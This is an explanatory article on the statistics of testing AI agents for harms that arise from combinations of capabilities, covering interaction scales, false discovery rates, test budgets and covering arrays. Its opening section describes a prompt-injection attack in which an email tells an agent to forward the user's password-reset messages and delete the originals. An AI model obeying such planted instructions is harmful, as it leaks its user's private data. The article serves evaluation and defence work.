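# Testing combinations of AI capabilities: how their number grows, and how to control false findings

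## What an interaction is, and how a test for one can go wrong

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, often one capability or one tool at a time. Combination testing looks for harm that appears only, or mostly, when several capabilities, tools or circumstances come together. Its theory comes from two older parts of statistics, the study of interaction and the study of multiple comparisons. Epidemiologists worked out much of the theory of interaction while studying the causes of disease. Work on multiple comparisons deals with the errors that accumulate when someone runs many tests.

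An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools and act through them. Suppose one agent can read its user's private files but cannot send anything out, and another can send messages to any address but cannot open the files. Neither can leak the files, so a tester who examined only these two would have nothing to report. An agent with both abilities can leak them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models follow instructions wherever these appear in their input. An attacker can therefore email the agent a request to forward the user's password-reset messages and delete the originals. The full case has three parts: private data, a way to send it out, and exposure to text that an attacker controls.

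Each of these parts is an element, meaning one capability, tool or context that can be present or absent in a test. The definition includes tools and contexts because testers can vary them too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate the capability under test from its "operational context", which includes the tools, settings and computing budget. One product can contain several elements. Willison describes a single GitHub connector that had all three parts of the attack: it could read public issues (which anyone can file), reach private code and publish proposed changes. A combination of order k is a set of k elements present together, so a pair has order 2 and a triple has order 3.

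### Two elements, four harm rates

Suppose testers run the agent many times in each of four settings and record the harm rate, which is the share of runs that end in a harm on a list fixed in advance. The list is broad enough that even an agent with neither ability sometimes causes one of them. The figures are invented.

| | Cannot send data out | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot read private files | 10% | 20% |
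| Can read private files | 20% | 40% |

The main effect of an element is the change in outcome from adding it, averaged over the settings of the others. Adding file access raises the harm rate by 10 percentage points when the agent cannot send and by 20 when it can, so the main effect is 15 points. (Epidemiologists often use the phrase for the effect with the other element absent, which would be 10.)

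An interaction is the part of a combination's effect that its elements' separate effects do not predict. The prediction depends on how the effects are assumed to combine. In this example, the harm rate is 10% at baseline, 20% with either element alone and 40% with both. If effects add, each element contributes 10 points, so the predicted rate for the pair is 30% and the interaction is 10 points. If effects multiply, each element doubles the rate, so the predicted rate is 40% and there is no interaction. A third method multiplies the odds, which are the ratio of harmful to harmless runs. Either element alone moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Applying that factor twice gives 9:16, or a harm rate of 36%, which leaves an interaction of 4 points. Because the same data can show a large interaction, a small one or none, a claim of interaction means little unless the scale is stated.

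Let p₁₁ be the rate with both elements, p₁₀ the rate with only the first, p₀₁ the rate with only the second, and p₀₀ the rate with neither. The additive interaction is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, which is zero when there is no interaction on the additive scale. The multiplicative interaction is the ratio p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁), and a value of one means there is no interaction on that scale.

In real data, an interaction can be positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers not exposed to asbestos, and 4.5% for people with both exposures. The joint risk is about 3 percentage points above the additive prediction but only 0.78 times the multiplicative prediction. The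 paper also reports that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. A claim of "an interaction" that doesn't name the scale may therefore mean only that both factors matter.

Some interactions appear whether effects are measured as differences or as ratios. In a pure interaction, an element has no effect in one setting and some effect in another. In a crossover interaction, it raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. For example, in a breast cancer trial, younger patients with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it.

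There is a good argument for using the additive scale in safety decisions, because it measures the number of extra cases. In the table, giving 100 runs the ability to send data produces 10 more harmful runs if the agent cannot read private files and 20 more if it can. Anyone deciding where to withhold the ability needs that comparison, but the multiplicative measure leaves it out and shows no interaction. VanderWeele and Knol give a medical example. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of venous thrombosis by about the same factor whether or not a woman carries a mutation called factor V Leiden. Carriers start from a risk roughly seven times higher, so the same factor means many more clots. The mutation therefore matters to the decision, although the similar factors could suggest that it doesn't.

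One argument for the multiplicative scale is that effects expressed as ratios seem to vary less from one study to another, although this may partly reflect how easily tests on each scale detect variation. Ratios are also convenient, since logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, automatically yields a ratio of odds. This convenience seems to have shaped practice. In a sample of 75 epidemiological studies from leading journals, 61% assessed interaction in some form, but only one study reported it on the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, which takes an AI tester no extra work if the report includes all four rates.

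### A measured case

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, filled in such a table for real agents. They studied skills, which are packaged procedures that an agent can load. They paired a read-only discovery skill, which finds a target such as a file or a device, with an execution skill, which acts on targets. They ran 150 cases on nine language models, five times each, in a sandbox where the damage was simulated. Under instructions that did not tell the agent to chain the skills, the harm rate averaged over the models was 0% with neither skill, 0% with the discovery skill alone, 1.4% with the execution skill alone and 33.6% with both.

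The additive interaction is 32.2 points, nearly the whole effect. The multiplicative interaction can't be calculated here because that would require dividing by zero. The additive figure averages over large differences between models. With both skills, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, so a pair that interacts in one model may not interact in another.

Some of the contrast comes from the scoring. A run counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the same target that the discovery skill had found, and a run with one skill could hardly meet that condition. The near-zero rates for single skills are therefore weaker evidence of harmlessness than they seem. This problem does not affect the 33.6% rate, because the scoring did not force the agents to connect the two skills.

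The discovery skill also shows why an element's main effect differs from the result of testing it alone. The skill added nothing by itself, but its main effect is 16.1 points because the average includes runs in which the execution skill was also present. Testing elements one at a time never produces those runs.

The claim that some harms needed both elements is stronger than the claim that rates depart from a prediction. VanderWeele and Knol set out when the four rates can show this, provided that nothing else differs between the groups, as in a controlled test. If neither element ever prevents a harm, a positive additive interaction is enough, and its size is a lower bound on the share of runs in which harm needs both. In the invented table, at least 10% of runs would then end in harm with both elements but not with just one. That condition is strong, because an agent that can send messages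 might sometimes use them to warn its user. Without the condition, the joint rate has to exceed the sum of the two single rates. In the invented table, the joint rate of 40% is no more than 20% plus 20%, so the question stays open. The skills data pass this test easily, subject to the reservation about scoring.

### What a single test can get wrong

In practice, each rate is estimated from a limited number of runs, so it varies by chance. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that there is no effect, such as that the additive interaction of reading and sending is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as far from it as the data observed. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis and report a finding when the p-value is below 0.05.

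Suppose the testers make 100 runs in each of the four settings and observe exactly the rates in the invented table. The estimated interaction is 10 points, but its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is about 8 points. The p-value is about 0.21, meaning that if there were no interaction, roughly one in five such experiments would show a departure at least this large in either direction. The testers would therefore not report an interaction. This result does not mean there is a 21% chance of no interaction, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true. It also does not show that the pair is safe.

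A false alarm occurs when a test rejects a true null hypothesis. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5 in 100 tests of pairs that do not interact will produce a false alarm.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If the true rates are those in the table, 100 runs per setting give a power of about 24% for the additive interaction. To reach 80%, a common target, the testers would need about 510 runs per setting, or about 2,040 in all. The original 400 runs have a power of about 96% for the main effect of 15 points. The interaction is harder to detect partly because it is smaller, and partly because it is a difference between two differences, so the noise in all four rates adds up, whereas a main effect averages it. Even if the two effects were equal in percentage points, the interaction would take four times as many runs. An experiment large enough to test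 individual elements can therefore be far too small to test how pairs of them interact.

A miss is a dangerous combination that nobody tested, or that somebody tested without detecting the danger. Only the second kind is a type II error, the statistical term for failing to detect a real effect. In the example, the chance of missing the interaction after testing for it is 76%. Rare harms are easy to miss even when no one is testing for an interaction. A combination that causes harm in 1 run out of 100 has a 37% chance of causing none in 100 runs.

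With a fixed number of runs, reducing false alarms increases misses. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts false alarms to a fifth, but in the example it also cuts the power from 24% to about 9%.

### Many tests at once

This trade-off gets worse as the number of tests grows. Statisticians had noticed this before the Second World War, but *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons* (Benjamini and Braun, 2002) describes their efforts as scattered until John Tukey wrote the first full treatment in 1953. In one of his examples, a researcher runs 250 independent tests at the 0.05 level when there are no real effects to find. On average, 12.5 of the tests will still come out significant. Even 18 significant results would be weak evidence of a real effect, because chance alone produces that many or more about 8% of the time.

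Statisticians measure false findings across many tests in two main ways. The family-wise error rate, which goes back to Tukey's monograph, is the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests made. With 14 independent tests at 0.05 and no real effects, it is 51%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counted as zero when nothing is reported. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced it as a target for control. If a laboratory reports 20 interactions per study and on average one of them is false, its FDR is 5%.

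The two can lie far apart. Imagine 100 independent tests of pairs, 10 of which really interact, with a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%. On average the results would be:

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Real interaction | 8 | 2 | 10 |

With 90 chances for a false alarm, the probability of at least one, which is the family-wise error rate, is about 99%. The FDR is only about a third, but it depends on power as well as on the threshold. At the 24% power of the earlier example, the same tests would produce on average 2.4 real findings and 4.5 false ones, so nearly two thirds of the reported findings would be false. Low power therefore makes reported findings less reliable, in addition to causing studies to miss real interactions.

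When no effect is real, the two rates are equal, because any finding is then false and the false share is 100%. In every other case the FDR is equal or lower. Benjamini and Hochberg say the choice between them depends on how the results will be used. The family-wise rate suits cases where a single error would probably make the overall conclusion wrong, as when a hospital compares several new treatments with the standard one and adopts one of those that did better. The FDR suits screening, where a second round of tests will check each lead and a false lead mainly wastes work. Their examples include screening drug candidates and running experiments that vary many factors at once, which is similar to searching for dangerous pairs of capabilities.

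Neither the family-wise error rate nor the FDR counts missed interactions. Both are zero for a tester who reports nothing, no matter how many dangerous pairs are in the sample. In the table above, 2 of the 10 real interactions go unreported, compared with 7 or 8 at 24% power.

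## How quickly combinations outgrow a test budget

Suppose an agent has 40 elements, each either present or absent. Testing them one at a time takes 40 tests. To form a pair, there are 40 choices for the first element and 39 for the second, which makes 1,560. This counts each pair twice, once in each order, so there are 780 pairs to test.

In general, the number of combinations of order k among n elements is

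C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For 40 elements, the formula gives 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and 91,390 sets of four. Each new tool adds more than the one before it. A 41st element brings 40 new pairs, 780 new triples and 9,880 new sets of four, because it can join every existing element, pair and triple.

*Limitations*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, describes the growth in combinations as exponential and comprehensive testing as "fundamentally intractable". That is right if a harm might need any number of elements, since 40 elements form about 1.1 trillion different sets. The growth is slower if the number of elements in each combination is fixed. Doubling the elements from 40 to 80 multiplies the pairs by about 4, the triples by about 8 and the sets of four by about 17. The difficulty of comprehensive testing therefore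 depends mostly on how many elements a harm needs.

### What order and settings add

The formula does not account for the order in which an agent uses its elements, which often matters. For example, an agent can leak a private file in a message only if it reads the file before sending the message. An agent can use a set of k elements in k! orders, which is 2 for a pair, 6 for a triple and 24 for a set of four.

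An element can also have several versions. File access, for example, might cover one folder, a shared drive or the whole disk. If each element has m versions, the number of combinations of order k rises by a factor of mᵏ. The table shows both effects for 40 elements.

| | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each element present or absent | 780 | 9,880 | 91,390 |
| Order also matters | 1,560 | 59,280 | 2,193,360 |
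| Three versions of each element | 7,020 | 266,760 | 7,402,590 |
| Order and three versions | 14,040 | 1,600,560 | 177,662,160 |

Real tests vary even more than this. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, describe a test of an agent as a user's request, a state of the environment and an ordered sequence of tool calls, each with its own arguments. A money transfer can be safe with a fresh account number but harmful with one left over from an earlier step. They used a language model to generate new cases for 12 environments from three published safety benchmarks. More than 20% of the new cases ended unsafely, even though the agents had been given safety rules derived from those benchmarks. Another language model judged what was unsafe, and the main experiments used small, older models, so the percentage may not carry over to current agents. Still, the result suggests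 that a benchmark can cover a set of tools but omit many of the ways an agent might combine them.

Forty elements is also a modest number. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) counted 211,575 pairs among 651 agent skills that had each passed inspection alone. The same skills form about 45.8 million triples. The count depends on how finely testers divide capabilities. Describing those skills by eight broad capabilities, such as reading files or making outbound network connections, leaves only 28 pairs of capabilities.

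### The price of clearing one combination

Clearing even one combination takes many runs. If the true harm rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1%, this probability drops below 5% once n reaches 299, so testers who see 299 clean runs can exclude a harm rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. The number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the harm rate, and excluding a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995.

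| | Combinations | Runs to exclude a 1% rate | Runs to exclude a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 780 | 233,220 | 2,336,100 |
| Triples | 9,880 | 2,954,120 | 29,590,600 |
| Sets of four | 91,390 | 27,325,610 | 273,713,050 |

Clearing every pair of the 651 skills at the 1% level would take about 63 million runs, and one run of an agent can involve many calls to a model. For comparison, *Limitations* mentions a single benchmark that takes more than 100,000 calls, and notes that independent researchers often can't afford testing on that scale.

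The totals assume that each run counts toward only one combination. A run with ten elements present contains 45 pairs, so a well-chosen set of runs could test the same combinations in fewer runs. However, the 95% confidence applies to each pair separately. If eight of the 780 pairs each had a harm rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them passed with 299 clean runs would be about one in three.

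### Why interactions take so many runs

Clean runs with both elements present show only that harm is rare for that pair. Measuring an interaction takes runs in all four settings. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why this takes so many runs. Suppose N runs are divided equally among the four settings, and the outcome has roughly the same standard deviation, σ, within each.

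The estimated main effect is the difference between two averages, each taken over N/2 runs. The variance of an average is σ² divided by the number of runs, and the variances of independent averages add up. The standard error is therefore

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The estimated interaction involves four averages, each taken over only N/4 runs. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

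which is twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so making up a factor of 4 takes 16 times as many runs.

The doubled standard error follows from the algebra, but Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. He considers this a reasonable default for an effect that is fairly stable, such as one of 15 points in one setting and 25 in the other. If the interaction is a fraction f of the main effect, it needs 4/f² times as many runs. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) reports matching results from simulated clinical trials, where an interaction as large as the overall treatment effect needed 4 times the sample, and one less than a fifth as large needed at least 100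 times. In the invented table of harm rates for reading files and sending data, the main effect was 15 points and the interaction 10, so the factor is 9. Detecting the main effect with 80% power takes about 227 runs, while detecting the interaction takes 2,040.

Epidemiologists define a main effect as the effect of one element when the other is absent. The main effect then has a larger standard error, so an interaction half its size needs 8 times as many runs as the main effect does, instead of 16.

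Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. The interactions it does detect will also look too big, because only an estimate inflated by chance can reach statistical significance in such a small study. Those estimates average more than three times the true size.

However, the 16-fold rule does not apply to elements that are harmless alone and dangerous together. In that case the interaction is twice the main effect, so f is 2 and the factor is 1. The agent skills that Xie and colleagues tested come close to this pattern. The discovery skill had a main effect of 16.1 points, and the interaction was 32.2 points. A few dozen runs in each setting would be enough to detect an interaction that large. The rule matters most for combinations that make an existing danger somewhat worse.

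For interactions like the one in the invented table, testing all 780 pairs separately at 2,040 runs each would take about 1.6 million runs. Testers could cut this to about 419,000 by using the same baseline runs for every pair and the same single-element runs for every pair that includes the element, but a shared set of runs that was unrepresentative by chance would distort many results at once.

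### The evidential ceiling

When a harm is rare enough, even many clean runs provide little evidence about it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, given a fixed testing budget. One hypothesis is that the harm rate has an elevated value, p, and the other is that it has an acceptable value, rp, where r is a fraction such as one half.

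The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ if the rate is elevated and (1 − rp)ⁿ if it is acceptable. A clean result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by the ratio of these two probabilities. If testers want to multiply those odds by τ or less, where τ is a fraction such as one tenth, the number of clean runs they need is

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, it takes 138 clean runs to halve the odds that the system has the elevated rate, 458 to cut them to a tenth and 915 to cut them to a hundredth. The 299-run standard differs because it is based only on how unlikely the clean runs would be at a rate of 1%, not on how likely they would be at a safer rate. Kaur derives τ from the stakes. If a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary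 delay, the odds should fall to a hundredth before release.

The same formula gives the lowest elevated harm rate at which N clean runs can meet the target, about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). If the acceptable rate is half the elevated one (r = 0.5), 100,000 clean runs can halve the odds (τ = 0.5) only when the elevated rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. Halving is a lenient target, and cutting the odds to a tenth with the same budget would require an elevated rate of at least 4.6 in 100,000.

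Kaur derives the ceiling for a single category of harm. It becomes much more restrictive when the budget is divided among combinations. Spreading the 100,000 runs evenly over 780 pairs gives each pair 128 runs and raises the boundary to about 1.1%. Spreading them over 9,880 triples gives each triple about 10 runs and raises the boundary to about 13%. Sets of four get roughly one run each, and a clean run then halves the odds only if the elevated harm rate is at least two thirds.

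These figures assume that the runs are approximately independent. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and an agent that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so testers need about 570 actual runs to match 299 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

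Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that nobody has measured the true rates of the rarest and most serious harms. The ceiling therefore doesn't show that any particular danger is beyond testing. Testers can also get more from the same budget by counting near misses as well as completed harms, because a more common event takes fewer runs to measure.

Another way is to search actively for failures. Kaur supposes, for illustration, that a team of experts who adapt each attempt to the last would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds no failure, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean runs to achieve the same reduction at an elevated failure rate of 0.1%. However, testers can measure the 90% only on a system they already know is dangerous, and each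 campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses.

### Why most alarms would be false

Testers who could afford to test all 780 pairs would still have to deal with false alarms. Suppose 1% of the pairs are dangerous, each test has 80% power and the threshold is 0.05. The average results would be:

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | 38.6 | 733.6 | 772.2 |
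| Dangerous | 6.2 | 1.6 | 7.8 |

The testers would report about 45 pairs, of which about 6 would be dangerous and 39 would be false alarms. They would miss 1 or 2 dangerous pairs. About 86% of the findings would be false, even though each test has only a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless pair, because harmless pairs outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, gets the same percentage for a medical screening test. If 1% of 10,000 people have mild cognitive impairment, a test with the same two error rates identifies 80 of those 100 people and wrongly flags 495 healthy ones. The percentage doesn't depend on the number of tests. With 78,000 pairs instead of 780, there would be 100 times as many true and false findings, and 86% would still be false.

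Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. Let R be the ratio of real effects to absent ones among the hypotheses tested, and let α be the threshold. The share of findings that are true is

power × R / (power × R + α).

A finding is more likely to be true than false only if power × R is greater than α, where R is the ratio of dangerous pairs to harmless ones and α is the significance threshold. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, there must be more than one dangerous pair for every 16 harmless ones, or about 46 among the 780 pairs.

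More runs alone won't solve this. Even with 100% power, the 39 false alarms would remain and make up about 83% of the findings. With the 24% power of the earlier 400-run example and a threshold of 0.05, the testers would find about 2 dangerous pairs, miss about 6 and still report 39 false ones. A stricter threshold helps much more. Colquhoun recommends 0.001, which would reduce the expected number of false alarms from 39 to less than one. Keeping 80% power at that threshold would take slightly more than twice as many runs per test.

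Testing larger combinations can make the problem worse if dangerous ones become a smaller share of the total. If 10 of the 9,880 triples were dangerous, the same tests would detect 8 of them and produce about 494 false alarms, so 98% of the findings would be false. Ioannidis describes a similar case in which a study tests 100,000 gene variants and about 10 of them affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and a threshold of 0.05, only about 12 in 10,000 findings would be true.

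The 1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In the earlier example, where 10% of the pairs interacted, only about a third of the findings were false. The findings are useful even when most of them are false, because about one reported pair in seven would be dangerous, compared with one in a hundred among all the pairs tested.

The calculation also applies only to statistical claims that a pair raises the harm rate. If an agent sends a private file to a stranger and does it again when testers repeat the run, the testers don't need a p-value to know that it can happen. They still need more runs to learn how often it happens and whether it requires both elements of the pair.

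## The case for covering every small combination

Combinatorial testing needs fewer runs because each run covers many combinations. Richard Kuhn, Raghu Kacker, Yu Lei and others developed the method for ordinary software, much of it at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) observe in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that software failures rarely depend on many conditions at once. If every failure in a system depends on at most t conditions, then a set of tests that contains every combination of t conditions will trigger every failure. For ten on/off settings, 13 tests are enough to cover every combination of any three settings, while testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this kind of testing "effectively exhaustive", but says it can't guarantee finding every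 defect.

### Building a covering array

A covering array is a small set of tests in which every combination of settings of any t elements appears at least once. Take t = 2 and three elements, A, B and C, each on or off. There are three pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 12 pair settings to cover. One test covers three of them, so at least four tests are necessary. Four are also enough:

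| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain each of off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on exactly once. Every element is off in test 1, and each is also off in one of the other three tests.

The same recipe works for 40 elements. Test 1 again has everything off. In eight further tests, each element is off in three and on in five, and no two elements are off in the same three. There are C(8, 3) = 56 ways to choose three tests out of eight, which is enough for 40 elements. To check that the nine tests cover every pair, take any two elements:

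- Both are off in test 1.
- Each is off in at least one test where the other is on, because their sets of three tests differ.
- Both are on in at least two tests, because between them they are off in at most six of the eight.

Nine tests therefore cover all 780 pairs in all four settings, and eight would not be enough. Each element defines two sets of tests, those where it is on and those where it is off, so 40 elements give 80 sets. For all four settings of every pair to appear, none of these sets can contain another. If B were on in every test where A is on, for example, the setting "A on, B off" would never appear. By Sperner's theorem, eight tests allow at most C(8, 4) = 70 sets of which none contains another, which is enough for only 35 elements.

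In general, N tests can cover all pairs among at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) on/off elements, where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. This gives 56 elements for nine tests, 126 for ten and 792 for thirteen. Thirteen tests would cover all 211,575 pairs of the 651 agent skills that Wang and colleagues counted.

### Why the number of tests grows so slowly

Every element needs its own pattern of on and off across the tests. Each additional test doubles the number of possible patterns, so it roughly doubles the number of elements the array can cover. The number of tests therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of elements.

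A similar result holds for larger combinations. Suppose testers choose every setting at random, and each of the n elements has v equally likely settings. One test contains a given combination of t settings with probability 1/vᵗ, so N tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. Since there are C(n, t) × vᵗ combinations of settings to cover, the expected number missed is

C(n, t) × vᵗ × (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.

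Once this number drops below one, at least one set of N tests must miss nothing. That happens when N reaches about vᵗ × ln[C(n, t) × vᵗ], which grows with the logarithm of n when t and v are fixed. For 40 on/off elements, the results are:

| | Settings to cover | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 3,120 | 28 |
| Triples | 79,040 | 85 |
| Sets of four | 1,462,240 | 220 |
| Sets of six | 245,656,320 | 1,227 |

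These are upper limits, and designed arrays can be much smaller. Covering all pairs takes 9 tests instead of 28, and Kuhn and colleagues report that 33 tests cover all triples of 34 on/off variables.

Adding versions of each element increases the number of tests far more than adding elements does. If each element can be absent or present in one of three versions, v rises from 2 to 4, and the factor vᵗ rises from 4 to 16 for pairs and from 64 to 4,096 for sets of six. NIST advises testers to keep the number of values per parameter below about ten, but reports that hundreds of parameters are no problem and that it has built test sets for more than 2,000.

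### How many conditions real failures need

A covering array guarantees only that every combination up to a chosen size appears. Whether that size is large enough depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure, and NIST began collecting evidence on this in 1999. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo combined their own analysis of a NASA system with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Kuhn and colleagues later added a study of network security software. The table shows the percentage of failures that required at most the given number of conditions.

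| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | | 100% |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | | |

The medical data come from 15 years of product recalls. The browser and server data come from bug reports on early releases of Mozilla and Apache, and the NASA data come from 329 error reports written while a large scientific database was in development. No failure in any of these studies needed more than six conditions. Kacker and Kuhn (2016) wrote in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody had yet reported a failure that needed more than six.

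Testing only pairs can miss many failures. Covering all pairs would have caught 97% of the medical-device failures but only 62% of the network security failures. Kuhn and colleagues therefore recommend covering combinations of four to six conditions where reliability is critical.

The maximum of six is less certain than it looks. People can report only the failures they have noticed and diagnosed, and a failure that needs eight conditions would rarely occur and would be hard to explain. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and the others may have been more complicated. But some browser and server reports didn't make clear which conditions were necessary, so the researchers may have overcounted. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. Several studies cited by NIST provide better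 support because they don't depend on what users happened to report. In these studies, covering combinations of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that programs branch on conditions such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300", and most of these conditions involve few variables. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software and found that 74% involved one variable and 94% at most two, although one involved 19. Kacker and Kuhn closely reproduced the failure data with a model based on the distribution of branch conditions and the share of combinations already seen in testing.

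This explanation applies to an agent's connectors and permission checks, which are ordinary software. It applies less clearly to the language model, whose behaviour comes from learned weights rather than branches a programmer wrote. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest choosing t from the failure history of similar systems. For example, if no failure in a long history has needed more than four conditions, testers should cover combinations of five. Testers of a new kind of agent don't have such a history.

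### When outcomes are random

Many conventional software faults are deterministic, so a combination that triggers a failure does so every time and needs to appear in only one test. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), a group from NIST and Virginia Tech, argue that one appearance may not be enough in an AI model's training data, because models learn from repeated examples and a single example may hardly affect them. They therefore measure both whether and how often each combination appears. In a pilot study with classical machine-learning algorithms, uneven coverage sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data did not always remove the effect.

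A similar problem arises because an agent may act differently on each test run. The nine-test array guarantees only two tests that include a given pair. If the pair causes harm in 1% of runs, there is a 98% chance that neither test will show harm.

Each test can be run 299 times, the number needed to exclude a harm rate of 1%. The nine tests then take 2,691 runs, compared with 233,220 for testing the 780 pairs separately. For sets of four, the 220 tests take 65,780 runs, compared with about 27 million for testing each set separately. Repetition multiplies the number of runs by the same factor in both approaches, so the relative saving remains.

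However, the clean runs rule out a harm rate of 1% only for the mixture of elements in each test. They provide little evidence about a pair on its own if the other elements in the test can prevent the harm.

### Masking and finding the cause

If the off settings are spread evenly, each of the eight main tests in the array has 25 elements on. Some of these elements may hide a danger that others create. For example, an element that requires a person to approve outgoing messages could stop an agent from leaking a file it would otherwise send. The nine tests are guaranteed to include one with both file access and sending on, but the approval step may be on in every such test.

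An array that covers triples does guarantee this, because "file access on, sending on, approval off" is one of the 79,040 three-element settings it covers. Each additional element that could block the harm by itself raises the order needed by one. A dangerous pair with four possible blockers therefore needs an array of order 6, which takes at most 1,227 tests for 40 elements. The number of tests is manageable if there are few blockers, but testers may not know how many there are.

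A harmful run also doesn't show which elements caused the harm. With 25 elements on, any of 300 pairs could be the cause. Kuhn and colleagues narrow the list by removing every combination that also appears in a test that passed. They acknowledge that many candidates usually remain and that finding the exact cause may take much more testing. The method is less reliable when outcomes are random, because a dangerous combination can pass by luck and be removed from the list.

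Testers can also repeat the harmful test with one element switched off at a time. Suppose the harm occurs in 40% of runs. If switching off an element made no difference, the chance of 15 runs in a row without harm would be less than 1 in 2,000. Checking all 25 elements this way takes 375 runs. If the harm occurred in only 1% of runs, each element would need 299 runs, for a total of about 7,500. The method fails if two separate combinations cause the same harm, because switching off an element in one leaves the other in place.

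### When attackers choose the combination

Most of the failures in the NIST data were accidents. But an attacker can look for a combination that almost never occurs in normal use and produce it deliberately. A covering array has an advantage here over tests sampled from ordinary use, because it includes every small combination, however rare.

There is also some evidence that attacks need few conditions. Kuhn and colleagues examined 3,045 reported denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. One condition was enough for 93% of them, two were enough for 99%, and none needed more than three. But this is only one type of vulnerability, and 38% of the failures in the network security study needed at least three conditions.

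The more serious difficulty is that a covering array guarantees coverage only of the elements and settings its designers chose, and attackers can use others. Some of these are easy to add. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that their approach might work less well when failures depend on the order of events, and NIST has since developed arrays that cover sequences. Two tests cover both orders of every pair if each uses all the elements and the second reverses the order of the first. The wording of an attack is much harder to include, because there is no short list of possible values.

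### What tests on AI models have found

NIST and Virginia Tech now jointly run a project called *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. It focuses on measuring how well test and training data cover the conditions a system may meet, such as the rain, fog, lighting and road markings a self-driving car has to handle. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have also begun to apply combinatorial testing to large language models.

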